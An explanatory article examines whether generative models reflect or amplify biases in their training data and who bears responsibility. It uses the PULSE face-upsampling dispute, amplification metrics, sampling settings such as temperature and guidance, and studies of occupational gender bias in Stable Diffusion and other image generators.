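# Whether generative models reflect or amplify their training data, and who is responsible for the difference

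## What it means to reflect or amplify training data

A generative model is a computer program trained on a large collection of examples to produce new text, images or sound. Training pushes the model to imitate those examples, so people often say that its output reflects the data. In the strict sense, a model reflects a pattern when the pattern appears in the output in the same proportion as in the data. The model amplifies the pattern if it comes out stronger in the same direction, damps it if it comes out weaker, and reverses it if it points the other way. All of these terms depend on the baseline used for comparison, and a model can amplify a pattern against one baseline while reflecting it against another. A company that passed on what it found on the web also seems to bear a different responsibility from one whose own choices made a stereotype worse.

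### The PULSE dispute

The question reached a wide public in June 2020 through PULSE (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a system from Duke University that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. Because many sharp faces shrink to the same blurred one, PULSE looks for a face that shrinks to match the input, rather than trying to recover the original. It searches the faces that another model, StyleGAN, can generate, starting from a random one and altering it over 100 small steps. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia built StyleGAN and trained it on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of portrait photographs.

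On 19 June a programmer announced an easy-to-run version of PULSE on Twitter. The next day another user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man's face. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reported that PULSE also produced distinctly white faces from photographs of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. VentureBeat reported that it made Muhammad Ali white and Samuel L. Jackson blonde.

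Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Facebook's chief AI scientist, offered an explanation on 21 June: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." Flickr-Faces-HQ consisted mainly of white people, he wrote, and the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in machine learning, answered: "You can’t just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online AI research magazine, collected the exchange. LeCun replied that he had never written "only", and he listed five sources of bias: the data, the hand-designed features, the architecture, the objective and the manner of deployment. But he held that modern networks learn their features from raw input, which leaves data as the main source. As a remedy, he suggested showing the network each category equally often during training. One reply was that this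 is an algorithmic choice too. The argument then turned to tone and to who was lecturing whom, and LeCun announced that he was leaving Twitter (Synced, 2020).

Menon and colleagues at Duke first wrote that PULSE had probably inherited the bias from StyleGAN's dataset. They later added a section to their paper in which they considered four explanations. Neither changing the region of StyleGAN's range that PULSE searches nor trying many new random starts seemed to have any effect. PULSE found a matching face less often for Black people (79.2% of attempts) than for white people (83.4%), but most often for Latino people (90.2%), and the team doubted that this was the main cause. The remaining explanation was bias in StyleGAN itself. An outside analysis they quoted had classed 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces as white, 13.8% as Asian and 10.1% as Black. Those figures describe StyleGAN's output, so without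 the same count for its training data, Flickr-Faces-HQ, they cannot settle whether StyleGAN reflected that data or amplified it.

The artist Mario Klingemann thought the search method was at fault. He told The Verge that he had used the same StyleGAN with a different one and got more varied faces from the same pixelated image of Obama. His result is hard to reconcile with the Duke team's remark about random starts, and neither side published enough to settle the question.

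A year later, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. They trained a newer StyleGAN on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then gave PULSE blurred pictures in the same ratio, 500 dogs and 125 cats. At a resolution of 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 of the cats into dogs and 10 of the dogs into cats. Cats therefore made up 34 of the 625 outputs, or about 5%, compared with 20% of the training data. With a generator trained on 80% cats, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and one of 500 cats into a dog. The team also tried posterior sampling, which draws at random from the sharp images compatible with the blur, each according to its probability. With the generator trained on 20% cats, this method turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats, so cats made up about 18% of the output.

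Their explanation is a simple calculation. Suppose four in five animals are dogs, and a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce any given blurred picture. Even for the most catlike blur, the probability of a dog is then at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A procedure that always returns the most likely answer therefore returns a dog every time.

LeCun's remark about Senegal holds up, at least for pets, because switching the majority animal in the training data also reversed the errors. But Gebru's objection holds up too. The data had one cat for every four dogs, while PULSE returned one cat for every seventeen dogs, and that gap came from the search.

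Suresh and Guttag, in a later revision of *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2019), objected that LeCun's sentence treats data as a fixed object, when people chose what to collect and how to label it, though they did not call the sentence false. Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, disputed the idea that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset, which she called a "surprisingly sticky belief". Her examples are choices that look purely technical, such as the length of training or the use of differential privacy (a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any single record). Both can change how accurate a model is for groups with few examples. *Bias in the Machine?* restates her argument that to repair the data, developers must know beforehand which sensitive attributes will matter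 and have complete and reliable labels for them. Developers rarely have this knowledge or these labels. Hooker does not deny that data matters, but she argues that changing a model's design may take fewer resources than collecting comprehensive data.

### How training produces imitation

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a generative model. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next (a token may be a word or part of one). The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats the process over an enormous body of text. A diffusion image model, such as Stable Diffusion, learns to remove artificial noise that has been added to pictures. Pretraining produces a base model. A base language model can continue a text plausibly,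 but it makes a poor assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, developers make the model more likely to give answers preferred by human raters, or by a scoring model that stands in for them. The finished model still produces only probabilities. Software then picks an actual word or image, a step called sampling, and whoever runs that software chooses the settings.

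Pretraining by itself gives a strong reason to expect reflection. Take a sentence that the training text continues with "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30% of the time, and let q be the probability that the model gives to "he". The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. Averaged over the data, it comes to

loss(q) = −0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

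The slope of this curve is zero only at q = 0.7, where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q). With natural logarithms, the average loss there is 0.611. A model that assigns "he" a probability of 0.84 has an average loss of 0.672, and one that assigns it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.389. A model that assigns "she" a probability of zero has an infinite loss the first time "she" appears. For any number of possible words, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the data. This is because the loss equals a fixed amount, set by how unpredictable the data is, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the probabilities match. Jalal and colleagues prove a counterpart for image reconstruction. A procedure has the lowest such loss over a set of groups exactly when, for each blurred input, it returns each group in proportion to the probability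 that the input came from that group.

Exaggeration, then, costs a model something during pretraining, and the puzzle is where it comes from. There are several places to look.

One factor is the model's capacity. The argument above assumes a model flexible enough to match the data and trained long enough to do so. A model that is too small or undertrained relies on coarse cues. The training method also matters. StyleGAN belongs to a family of generators trained to produce outputs that a second network classifies as real. In practice, such generators can leave out parts of their data. They tend to suffer from mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few typical outputs where its data contains many, and Menon and colleagues suspected that this had made PULSE's bias worse.

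The prompt also matters. A model matches the proportions in similar contexts in its training data, so it has to extrapolate when a prompt is phrased unlike anything in the training text. Researchers write short, bare test prompts, whereas captions on the web tend to be detailed.

Post-training changes the objective from minimising prediction loss, which a model does by matching the data, to maximising a reward. If raters slightly prefer one answer to another, the model gets the highest average score by giving the preferred answer every time. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, which reduces this effect without removing it, and a reward can still multiply a small habit in a chatbot's prose. It is hard to predict whether post-training will strengthen or weaken a given bias. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*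 that preference training may reduce a bias or introduce a new one from the raters, and that each stage could amplify, preserve or dampen what it receives. They describe this as a gap in knowledge, since few studies have followed a bias through all the stages.

Operators can also insert instructions that the user never sees. According to the same paper, when requests to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 for a "CEO" produced mostly white men, the company silently added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which changed the output without changing the model. Finally, text and images made by models end up in the training data of later models, so even a later model that reflects its data perfectly will reproduce the earlier model's distortions.

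### Temperature

Sampling settings deserve a worked example, because they can change proportions without any retraining. The commonest is temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the 70/30 split between "he" and "she" becomes

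0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84

or about 84/16. As the temperature approaches zero the software always takes the likelier word, and the split becomes 100/0. Temperature 2 works the other way and damps the split to roughly 60/40. The model has learned the proportions of its data perfectly in all four cases.

When a model chooses between only two words, changing the temperature can never make the less likely word the more likely one. With more than two words, it can change which gender the output favours. Suppose the data favours women 60 to 40, but the 60 is divided equally between "she" and "her mother" while the whole 40 goes to "he". A model that always picks the most likely continuation will then write "he" every time, reversing the majority in the data even though the model has made no error. The software applies temperature at every word, so small shifts can also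 build up along a sentence in ways that can't be predicted from the split at any one word.

Low temperatures are popular because they make text more predictable and reduce odd word choices. Image generators have their own settings, such as guidance strength, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained diffusion models fixed and varied only the sampling procedure and its settings. Bias fell under some settings and rose under others, both in small models trained on deliberately skewed pictures and in Stable Diffusion. This result makes it hard to keep treating amplification as built into diffusion models, as earlier work had.

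### Measuring amplification

Researchers first measured amplification in software that labels photographs. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) used images in which annotators had recorded an activity and the person doing it. For each activity, they counted how often the person was a woman and how often a man. They called it amplification when a gender's majority in the training set grew larger in the model's labels for new pictures. Women made up 67% of the people shown cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the model's labels. For "tuning", the share of men rose from 88% to 100%. The average increase was 5 percentage points over all 212 activities, and 7.2 points for those in which one gender made up at least 70% of the training examples. The effect varied considerably by activity, and fewer than half (45.75%) showed any amplification.

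Unlike a generator, a labeller has to give one answer per picture. When the picture is ambiguous, the safest answer is the majority label, as in the dogs-and-cats example. The cooking figures are evidence of what happens when a system must choose the most likely option, but they do not show that the underlying probabilities were wrong.

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found faults in the 2017 measure, including that it ignores base rates. In the second dataset that Zhao and colleagues used, men outnumber women by about two and a half to one. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so the measure counts ovens as linked to men, although 56% is well below men's share of the pictures overall. The model's predictions paired ovens with women more often than the training data did, so bias fell by 10 points on this measure even though the real association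 between women and ovens had grown.

A second fault is that the old measure mixes two errors. Among the model's labels, the share of keyboards that went with a man rose from 70% to 83%. The model could have been predicting keyboards too often in pictures of men, or labeling too many keyboard users as men. Wang and Russakovsky measured these errors separately and found that the model labeled too many keyboard users as men but predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men.

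Their directional measure therefore consists of two numbers, one for each way round. For the influence of gender on the label, it takes each pairing of a group and a label and computes

Δ = P(model assigns the label | group) − P(label is correct | group)

Δ keeps its sign if the group and the label occur together in the data more often than expected by chance, and changes sign if they occur together less often. The average over all pairings is positive when the model amplifies the bias in the data, negative when the model reduces it, and zero when the model's labels are exactly as biased as the data.

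The 2017 model labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true share was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold for labelling someone a man until the two shares matched, and amplification by the old measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction reduced it only to 0.021. Nearly all of the amplification in that dataset had therefore come from a threshold that is easy to change.

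Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, investigated what makes a classifier amplify bias. They sorted ordinary pictures into two classes, inverted the colours of some to create two artificial groups, and controlled how strongly group correlated with class. Models amplified this correlation at nearly every intermediate strength, and very small and very large models amplified it more than those in between. The researchers surmise that the small models could learn only the easier cue, while the large ones could learn both and used the group to improve their predictions. Amplification was greatest early in training, when models had learned to recognise the colour inversion but not yet the objects. When the researchers made the class easy to recognise and the group hard, models reduced the bias early in training instead. In general, a model seems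 to rely on a group to the extent that the group is easier to recognise than the class it is supposed to recognise.

Minimising amplification took more regularisation (a restraint on the size of a model's internal numbers) than maximising accuracy did, so a developer may have to choose between the two. Hall and colleagues tested two-way image classifiers with artificial groups, and they say that language models need a separate study.

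For image generators, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, adapted the 2017 idea into a simple formula. With G as the percentage of women in the generated images for an occupation and T as the percentage in the training images,

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

If 25% of the engineers in the training images are women and 10% of the generated ones are, the training images are 25 points from an even split and the generated images are 40 points from it, so the amplification is 15 points. The formula ignores which gender is in the majority, so it cannot detect a reversal. An occupation that went from 10% women in the data to 90% in the output would score zero, the same as one that had not changed. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations in which the majority changes sides. That is sensible for an average of this sort, but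 it means the average excludes all reversals, however many occurred.

### Four baselines

All of these measures compare a model's output with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the answer. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses this problem in a related field, where the concern is that generated images are too close to individual training images. Judging whether they are too close requires knowing how close fresh, independent images would be. When the true distribution is unknown, the paper instead trains two models on separate parts of the data and tracks whether they diverge from each other.

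Four baselines are in common use for questions of proportion, and the engineer example shows how they differ. One is the set of all training images with "engineer" in the caption. Women appear in 25% of those images but only 10% of the generator's output, so the generator amplifies the imbalance by this baseline. This comparison measures whether the product as a whole shows fewer women than the material used to train it.

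Many of those captions, however, state the person's gender, and the test prompt did not. Among the training images whose captions leave gender out, about 10% show women, so the generator reflects its data when compared with this subset. This comparison addresses the narrower question of whether the model went wrong on the kind of request it was given, and anyone looking for a fault in the training needs this baseline rather than the first. Someone troubled by a page of male engineers may reasonably not care how captions on the web are worded.

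A third question is whether a model's output would mislead someone about the world, which can be tested against real-world statistics. Training data can differ from the world, so a model can reflect its data accurately and still misrepresent the world. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) compares what ten openly available language models wrote about people of a given race, sex and age with large US surveys. Plečko split each difference between groups into parts, such as the part that runs through education and income and the part that remains when those are held constant. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects that put the protected group at a disadvantage were amplified and 7% to 44% were reversed. In the survey, Black and Hispanic Americans were 3.8 percentage points less likely than white Americans to use marijuana every month, with sex,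 age, education and income held constant. In stories written by Google's Gemma 3 27B, they were 4.3 points more likely. Plečko sampled at temperature 1, so a low temperature cannot explain the difference. The comparison cannot show whether the training text or the post-training explains it, because the surveys are not the models' training data.

If a developer wants the share of women in a model's output to match the labour statistics, setting the same share in the training images does not achieve this. Biderman and colleagues list this case as an open problem and know of no training method that produces the target share.

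The fourth baseline is people's answers to the same question. Comparing a model's answers with theirs shows whether handing the task from a person to a model would change the result. People make errors too, so a model that matches them is not necessarily accurate and may be more accurate where it differs.

None of the four is a standard of fairness. The Verge gave the example of a set of faces that exactly mirrors the population of the United Kingdom. It would be mostly white, so a system trained on it would work better on white faces. In the pet example, posterior sampling produced close to the right proportions of cats and dogs, but it turned 56% of the cats into dogs and only 12% of the dogs into cats. Jalal and colleagues prove that when one group is in the majority and the input does not fully identify the group, no procedure can both keep the overall proportions and give every group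 the same chance of a correct picture.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

The meaning of "responsible" shifted several times in the PULSE dispute. Causal responsibility concerns what made the difference, which an experimenter establishes by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. An outcome can have several causes. Nvidia's choice of photographs, Duke's choice of search procedure and the release of a public demonstration all contributed to PULSE's rendering of Obama as a white man.

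Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or owes a remedy, and it depends on what people knew or could have found out and what else they could have done. The accountability researcher Deborah Raji made a moral charge when she told The Verge that "the negligence of not testing for this situation is astounding". Her charge holds whatever caused the problem, because a test on a few dozen varied faces would have exposed it. LeCun had written that such bias matters far more in a deployed product than in an academic paper. Raji thought this excused researchers too easily, because products inherit their methods. The computer scientist Charles Isbell similarly objected that talk of data moves responsibility away from the algorithm's designer.

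Statutes, contracts and courts assign legal responsibility, and they do not always assign it to whoever is morally at fault. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it did nothing blameworthy. If no law covers a harm, no one is legally responsible for it, even when the moral fault is plain.

Two positions on who is responsible for a model's output recur in these arguments. On the neutral-tool view, a model has no values of its own and its output depends on what people ask of it. Its users are therefore responsible for the output, much as the writer of a letter, and not the pen, is responsible for what it says.

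Developer responsibility is the view that the people who choose a model's data, training and settings are accountable for the foreseeable results, even if they did not intend those results or were not the only cause.

People who build such systems are divided over their responsibility for bias. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* reports interviews in which some participants, mainly developers and entrepreneurs, agreed that bias was a problem but said it was unintentional, and concluded that they had no duty to fix it. "We’re using the data we can get," one developer said. Others insisted on action but disagreed about whose job it was. Lack of intent is a good answer to an accusation of malice, but it doesn't answer Raji's accusation that nobody had checked.

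## Stable Diffusion's pictures of people at work

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. The London company Stability AI distributes it for free, and its early versions were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned pictures from the web. Researchers can therefore inspect both the pictures it generates and the ones it was trained on. Many researchers have given it prompts that name a job but not the person's sex, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", and counted the men and women in the results.

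### Comparisons with the workforce

Three early analyses concluded that image generators exaggerate stereotypes, and all three used the American workforce as their main baseline. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared them with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. By their measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% in the United States. All of the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were women, although women are only a slight majority of flight attendants. White people make up a larger share of American cooks than of chefs, but most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and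 colleagues concluded that the pictures reflect ideas about prestige as well as existing imbalances.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tested 146 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. To avoid assigning a sex to people who do not exist, they generated a reference set of faces from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, sorted these into 24 clusters of similar faces, and counted how many of the occupational pictures fell into clusters where "woman" was a leading term. The table groups the occupations into fifths by the percentage of US workers in each who are women. All figures are percentages.

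| Occupations | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures are better described as shifted towards men than as simply exaggerating stereotypes. Exaggeration would make women scarcer than in reality at the top of the table and more common at the bottom, but the generator is close to reality at both ends and shows too few women in the middle. In the fourth row, women are 68% of the workers but only 54% of the pictures, so the generator shrinks the female majority. The shift towards men is far larger in DALL-E 2. Part of the gap may come from the method, since a picture of a woman can land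 in a cluster that is not counted. Luccioni and colleagues also mention that OpenAI noticed DALL-E 2's bias get worse when the company filtered explicit pictures out of the training data.

Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) examined 300 Stable Diffusion pictures for each of 14 jobs and three words related to crime. Reporters labelled gender by hand in all 5,100 pictures. Women made up about 3% of the judges in the pictures, compared with 34% of judges in the US. About 70% of the fast-food workers in the pictures had darker skin, although 70% of American fast-food workers are white. Bloomberg acknowledged that the second comparison is rough, because skin tone is not the same as race.

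Stability AI told Bloomberg that AI models in general carry biases "representative of the datasets they are trained on". None of the three analyses can test this claim of reflection, because they compare the pictures with the workforce and not with the training data. Roos and colleagues make this point about the Bianchi paper in particular. The word "amplifies" in that paper's title is correct if the baseline is the labour statistics, but the paper doesn't show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data.

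### Comparisons with the training captions

Seshadri and colleagues tried to answer that question for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They wrote four prompts for each of 62 occupations. For an engineer, the prompts asked for a photo of the face, a portrait photo, a photo of the engineer smiling, and a photo of the engineer at work. They generated 500 pictures per prompt, or 124,000 per version. They also drew 500 pictures per occupation from LAION, choosing ones whose captions named the job. They used CLIP, a model that links pictures to text, to label gender in both sets. They dropped any picture that did not show exactly one face or for which CLIP's confidence was below 90%. Seven people checked 200 of the pictures, and CLIP's labels matched their majority verdict 98% of the time.

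Compared with all the training pictures whose captions name the job, version 1.4's pictures were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even split. By this measure, the model considerably amplifies the imbalance in its training data.

The comparison is flawed because it includes training pictures whose captions reveal the person's gender, while the prompt does not. In the engineer example given earlier, women make up 40% of the pictures with such captions and 10% of the others, which gives 25% overall. Since women make up 10% of the generated pictures, the amplification is 15 points when measured against all the training pictures, but |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0 points against only those whose captions leave gender out.

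The full results show more amplification for engineers than the illustration does. In the appendix, women make up 20.6% of the sampled training pictures of engineers and between 0% and 2.6% of version 1.4's output, depending on the prompt. That is 18 to 21 points of amplification against all captions. A baseline of 10% would still leave 7 to 10 points.

Captions mention gender more often for the unexpected sex because people who write captions tend to say what a reader would not assume. The word "mechanic" already suggests a man to many readers, so a picture of a man needs no comment, whereas a picture of a woman gets a caption like "smiling young female mechanic". In the LAION sample, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that revealed their gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Across occupations, the more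 women there are in the pictures of a job, the less often the captions point out that they are women (a correlation of −0.46).

This habit strongly affects what the model learns to draw for an occupation's name alone. Women are 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample but only about 9% of those whose captions don't reveal gender, because 68% of the women's captions reveal it and only 30% of the men's do. A model that has learned its data well will therefore draw roughly one woman for every ten men when the prompt just says "mechanic". Version 1.4 drew 1.6% women for the prompt that asked for a face, so the captions account for about half of the gap between the training sample and the generated images in this case.

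When Seshadri and colleagues removed all captions that revealed gender, the average amplification fell from 12.57 points to 8.66. Captions and prompts also differ in other ways. In LAION, "president" can mean the head of a company, a trade association or a basketball team's management, but given the prompt "a photo of the face of a president", the generator usually draws a head of state, often an American one. So the researchers used a text-similarity model to pick, for each occupation, the 500 captions most like the prompt. This alone reduced the average to 6.76 points. Combining it with the removal of gendered captions reduced the average to 4.35.

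They also gave the generator the original training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. This test is partly an easy one, because some captions state the person's gender, and the generator matched it in 98% of those cases. For captions that did not reveal gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are small, though statistically distinguishable from zero.

About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore disappears once the captions resemble the prompts. The remainder is 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" but 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of", and Seshadri and colleagues do not know why they differ. Small changes in a prompt's wording can move the share of women above or below their share in the training data. Women are 29% of the attorneys in the training sample, 9% of those in the generated portraits and 65% of those generated "at work".

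The average hides some large reversals. Women are 65% of the supervisors in the training sample, but between 5% and 18% of the generated ones. Surgeons shift the other way, from 30% women in the training sample to 82.5% in the generated faces. The majority gender switched for assistants, authors, dentists, painters and supervisors with all four prompts in both versions. Some of these reversals might shrink if the generated images were compared with training images whose captions matched the prompts more closely, but the paper does not explain them. They make it hard to accept that bare prompts simply reproduce what is in the data, even if the average comes close to that.

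How to find the matching pictures is also open to dispute. Seshadri and colleagues searched captions for the name of the job, which misses a picture of a teacher if the caption doesn't include the word "teacher". Felix Friedrich and colleagues instead selected LAION pictures by their resemblance to the prompt, and reported amplification. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence from such comparisons as inconclusive.

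Another gap is the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers before the model starts generating a picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 the encoder is part of CLIP, whose training data is not public. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions of them, and traces the differences in the pictures back to this first step. It found the same pattern in three versions of Stable Diffusion, which used two different encoders between them. Some of what looks like a reflection of LAION may therefore come from CLIP. CLIP also labelled the gender in the pictures, so any stereotypes it has could affect the measurement too, although they would affect training and generated pictures alike and partly cancel out.

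### Guidance and the number of steps

Zhang and colleagues avoided these difficulties by leaving out text. They trained image models from scratch on about 200,000 labelled portraits of celebrities and on a collection of fashion photographs, and had each model generate 10,000 pictures. For clear-cut attributes, including the person's sex, the share of pictures with the attribute shifted from its level in the training data by less than one percentage point on average. For matters of degree, such as looking young or smiling, it shifted by 3 to 5 points. Part of that larger shift comes from the automatic labeller. When many faces are close to the cut-off between "young" and "not young", a slight change in the pictures changes many of the labels. Small models and an older type of generator produced larger shifts than the large diffusion model. Zhang and colleagues say that the result may not extend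 beyond these two datasets, but it fits the argument that training by itself tends to make a capable model reflect its data.

They had also left out guidance, which almost every text-to-image product uses. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step it estimates the direction, called the score, in which the picture would become more probable. Developers hide the prompt during a fraction of the training, so the same model can estimate this direction with the prompt or without it. Classifier-free guidance combines the two:

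guided score = score with prompt + w × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

The part in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. If w is zero, the software follows what the model learned about pictures with that prompt. Raising w exaggerates whatever distinguishes those pictures from pictures in general. The person shown looks more like an engineer and, if men make up a larger share of engineers in the data than of people in general, also more like a man. Operators accept less variety in return for pictures that follow the prompt more closely.

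A simplified calculation shows how strong this can be. Suppose that sex is the only thing that varies, that half the people in pictures without a prompt are women, and that a quarter are women when the prompt is "engineer". The odds of a woman are then 1 to 1 without the prompt and 1 to 3 with it. Guidance turns them into

(odds with prompt)^(1 + w) / (odds without prompt)^w

With w = 1, the odds of a picture showing a woman are 1 to 9, so women fall from 25% to 10% of the pictures. With w = 2, the odds are 1 to 27, and women make up less than 4%. Real guidance acts on whole pictures over many steps and will not match these numbers exactly, but it moves the share of women in the same direction.

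Roos and colleagues measured the effect in models whose training data they controlled. In one set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, 90% of the pictures had the colour assigned to their digit. With weak guidance and few steps, fewer than 90% of the generated digits had their assigned colour. Stronger guidance raised the share above 90%. In another experiment, with ten digits, changing only the number of steps made the same trained model go from less biased than its data to more biased.

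The effect of guidance is expected from the formula, but the effect of the number of steps is harder to explain, and Roos and colleagues offer only a hypothesis. When the software takes few steps, each one is a crude approximation, and the errors may make the picture less typical. They suggest that a very large number of steps comes closest to what the model learned. If so, some of the reduction in bias with few steps comes from these errors.

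They also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As they increased the number of steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about one in twenty to about one in eighty. A standard score for picture quality levelled off while the share of men was still rising, so the later steps added bias but hardly any quality. Roos and colleagues did not attempt the caption matching needed for a baseline from the training data, so the experiment shows that a setting changes the output, but not whether either figure is higher than in the data.

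### Newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 date from 2022. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, repeated the guidance test on newer models, including FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs released in 2025. They split bias into the part present at a reference setting and the part that appears when the user changes the guidance. Across 33 occupations, the share of women in FLUX.2's pictures varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points as the guidance scale went from 1 (no extra guidance) to 5 (the default is 4). At the worst setting for each occupation, the share of women was on average 44 points away from 50%, where a gap of 50 points would mean that everyone pictured was the same sex.

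Compared with FLUX.2's output at low guidance, stronger guidance increased the share of the majority sex in 96% of the tests on jobs held mostly by men in the American workforce, but in only 40% of those on jobs held mostly by women. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the pictures that the model makes without a prompt, which contain more women than men. Guidance pushes the output away from those pictures, and therefore towards men.

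By the formula above, guidance can turn a majority into a minority. If women are 60% of the people in pictures generated without a prompt and 55% of those in pictures for some job, a guidance scale of 4 lowers their share for that job to about 40%. When Kim and colleagues altered the empty prompt so that it leaned more towards men, most of the asymmetry disappeared in Stable Diffusion 3 and a good part of it in FLUX.2. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected cause and the effect shrank. The same mechanism would produce the pattern in the table from Luccioni and colleagues, with too few women in the middle rows, though Kim and colleagues did not run this analysis on the systems in that table.

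It is less clear whether newer models are better overall. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men made up 77.0% of the people drawn by version 1.5, 77.3% by version 2.1, 81.0% by SDXL and 70.1% by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Compared with the US workforce, women were underrepresented by 27, 28, 31 and 20 percentage points respectively. The newest model improved mainly on jobs that women usually hold, and it did worse on pilots, drawing 98% of them as men.

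The shares of men reported in that study are somewhat doubtful. Gupta and Brown report that at least 76% of version 1.5's teachers were men, but Seshadri and colleagues, using the same version, found that between 58% and 87% were women, depending on the prompt. The two studies' prompts differ a little, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Gupta and Brown relied on DeepFace, an automatic labeller built for real photographs, and one of them checked it on 50 pictures. Seshadri and colleagues discarded doubtful faces and had seven people check 200. If DeepFace mislabels too many generated women as men, Gupta and Brown's shares of men are too high, though their comparison between versions may still hold. Kim and colleagues, who labelled gender with CLIP and used their own range of settings, found a greater gender imbalance in Stable Diffusion 3 than in version 1.5.

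Commercial products differ even more. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compares OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and a rival generator, Ideogram, with occupational statistics from Finland. In occupations with a balanced workforce, women appeared in 48% of Ideogram's pictures and 3% of DALL-E 3's. In occupations where more than nine in ten workers are women, the figures were 98% and 47%, so DALL-E 3 turned a large female majority into a minority. A later OpenAI model, GPT-image-1, looks less extreme in a small trial by Gupta and Brown. About two thirds of the workers it depicted in five heavily stereotyped jobs were men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models.

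*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) uses an even split between men and women as its baseline. Men appeared in 93% of the pictures for stereotypically male jobs and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared generated pictures with German employment statistics and found systematic bias in five generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and FLUX.1-dev. None of these newer studies compares a model with its own training captions. LAION made that comparison possible for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Without similar access to DALL-E 3's training data, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the shortage of women in its pictures comes from that data.

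### Short prompts and the developer

If Seshadri and colleagues are right that Stable Diffusion mostly draws what LAION shows under captions like the user's prompt, then Stability AI's statement to Bloomberg is roughly true. Most of the blame would fall on caption writers' habit of mentioning gender in cases like a female mechanic, though they did nothing wrong by describing her as female. A defender of the neutral-tool view could add that users get what they ask for, since the generator almost always follows the gender specified in a prompt.

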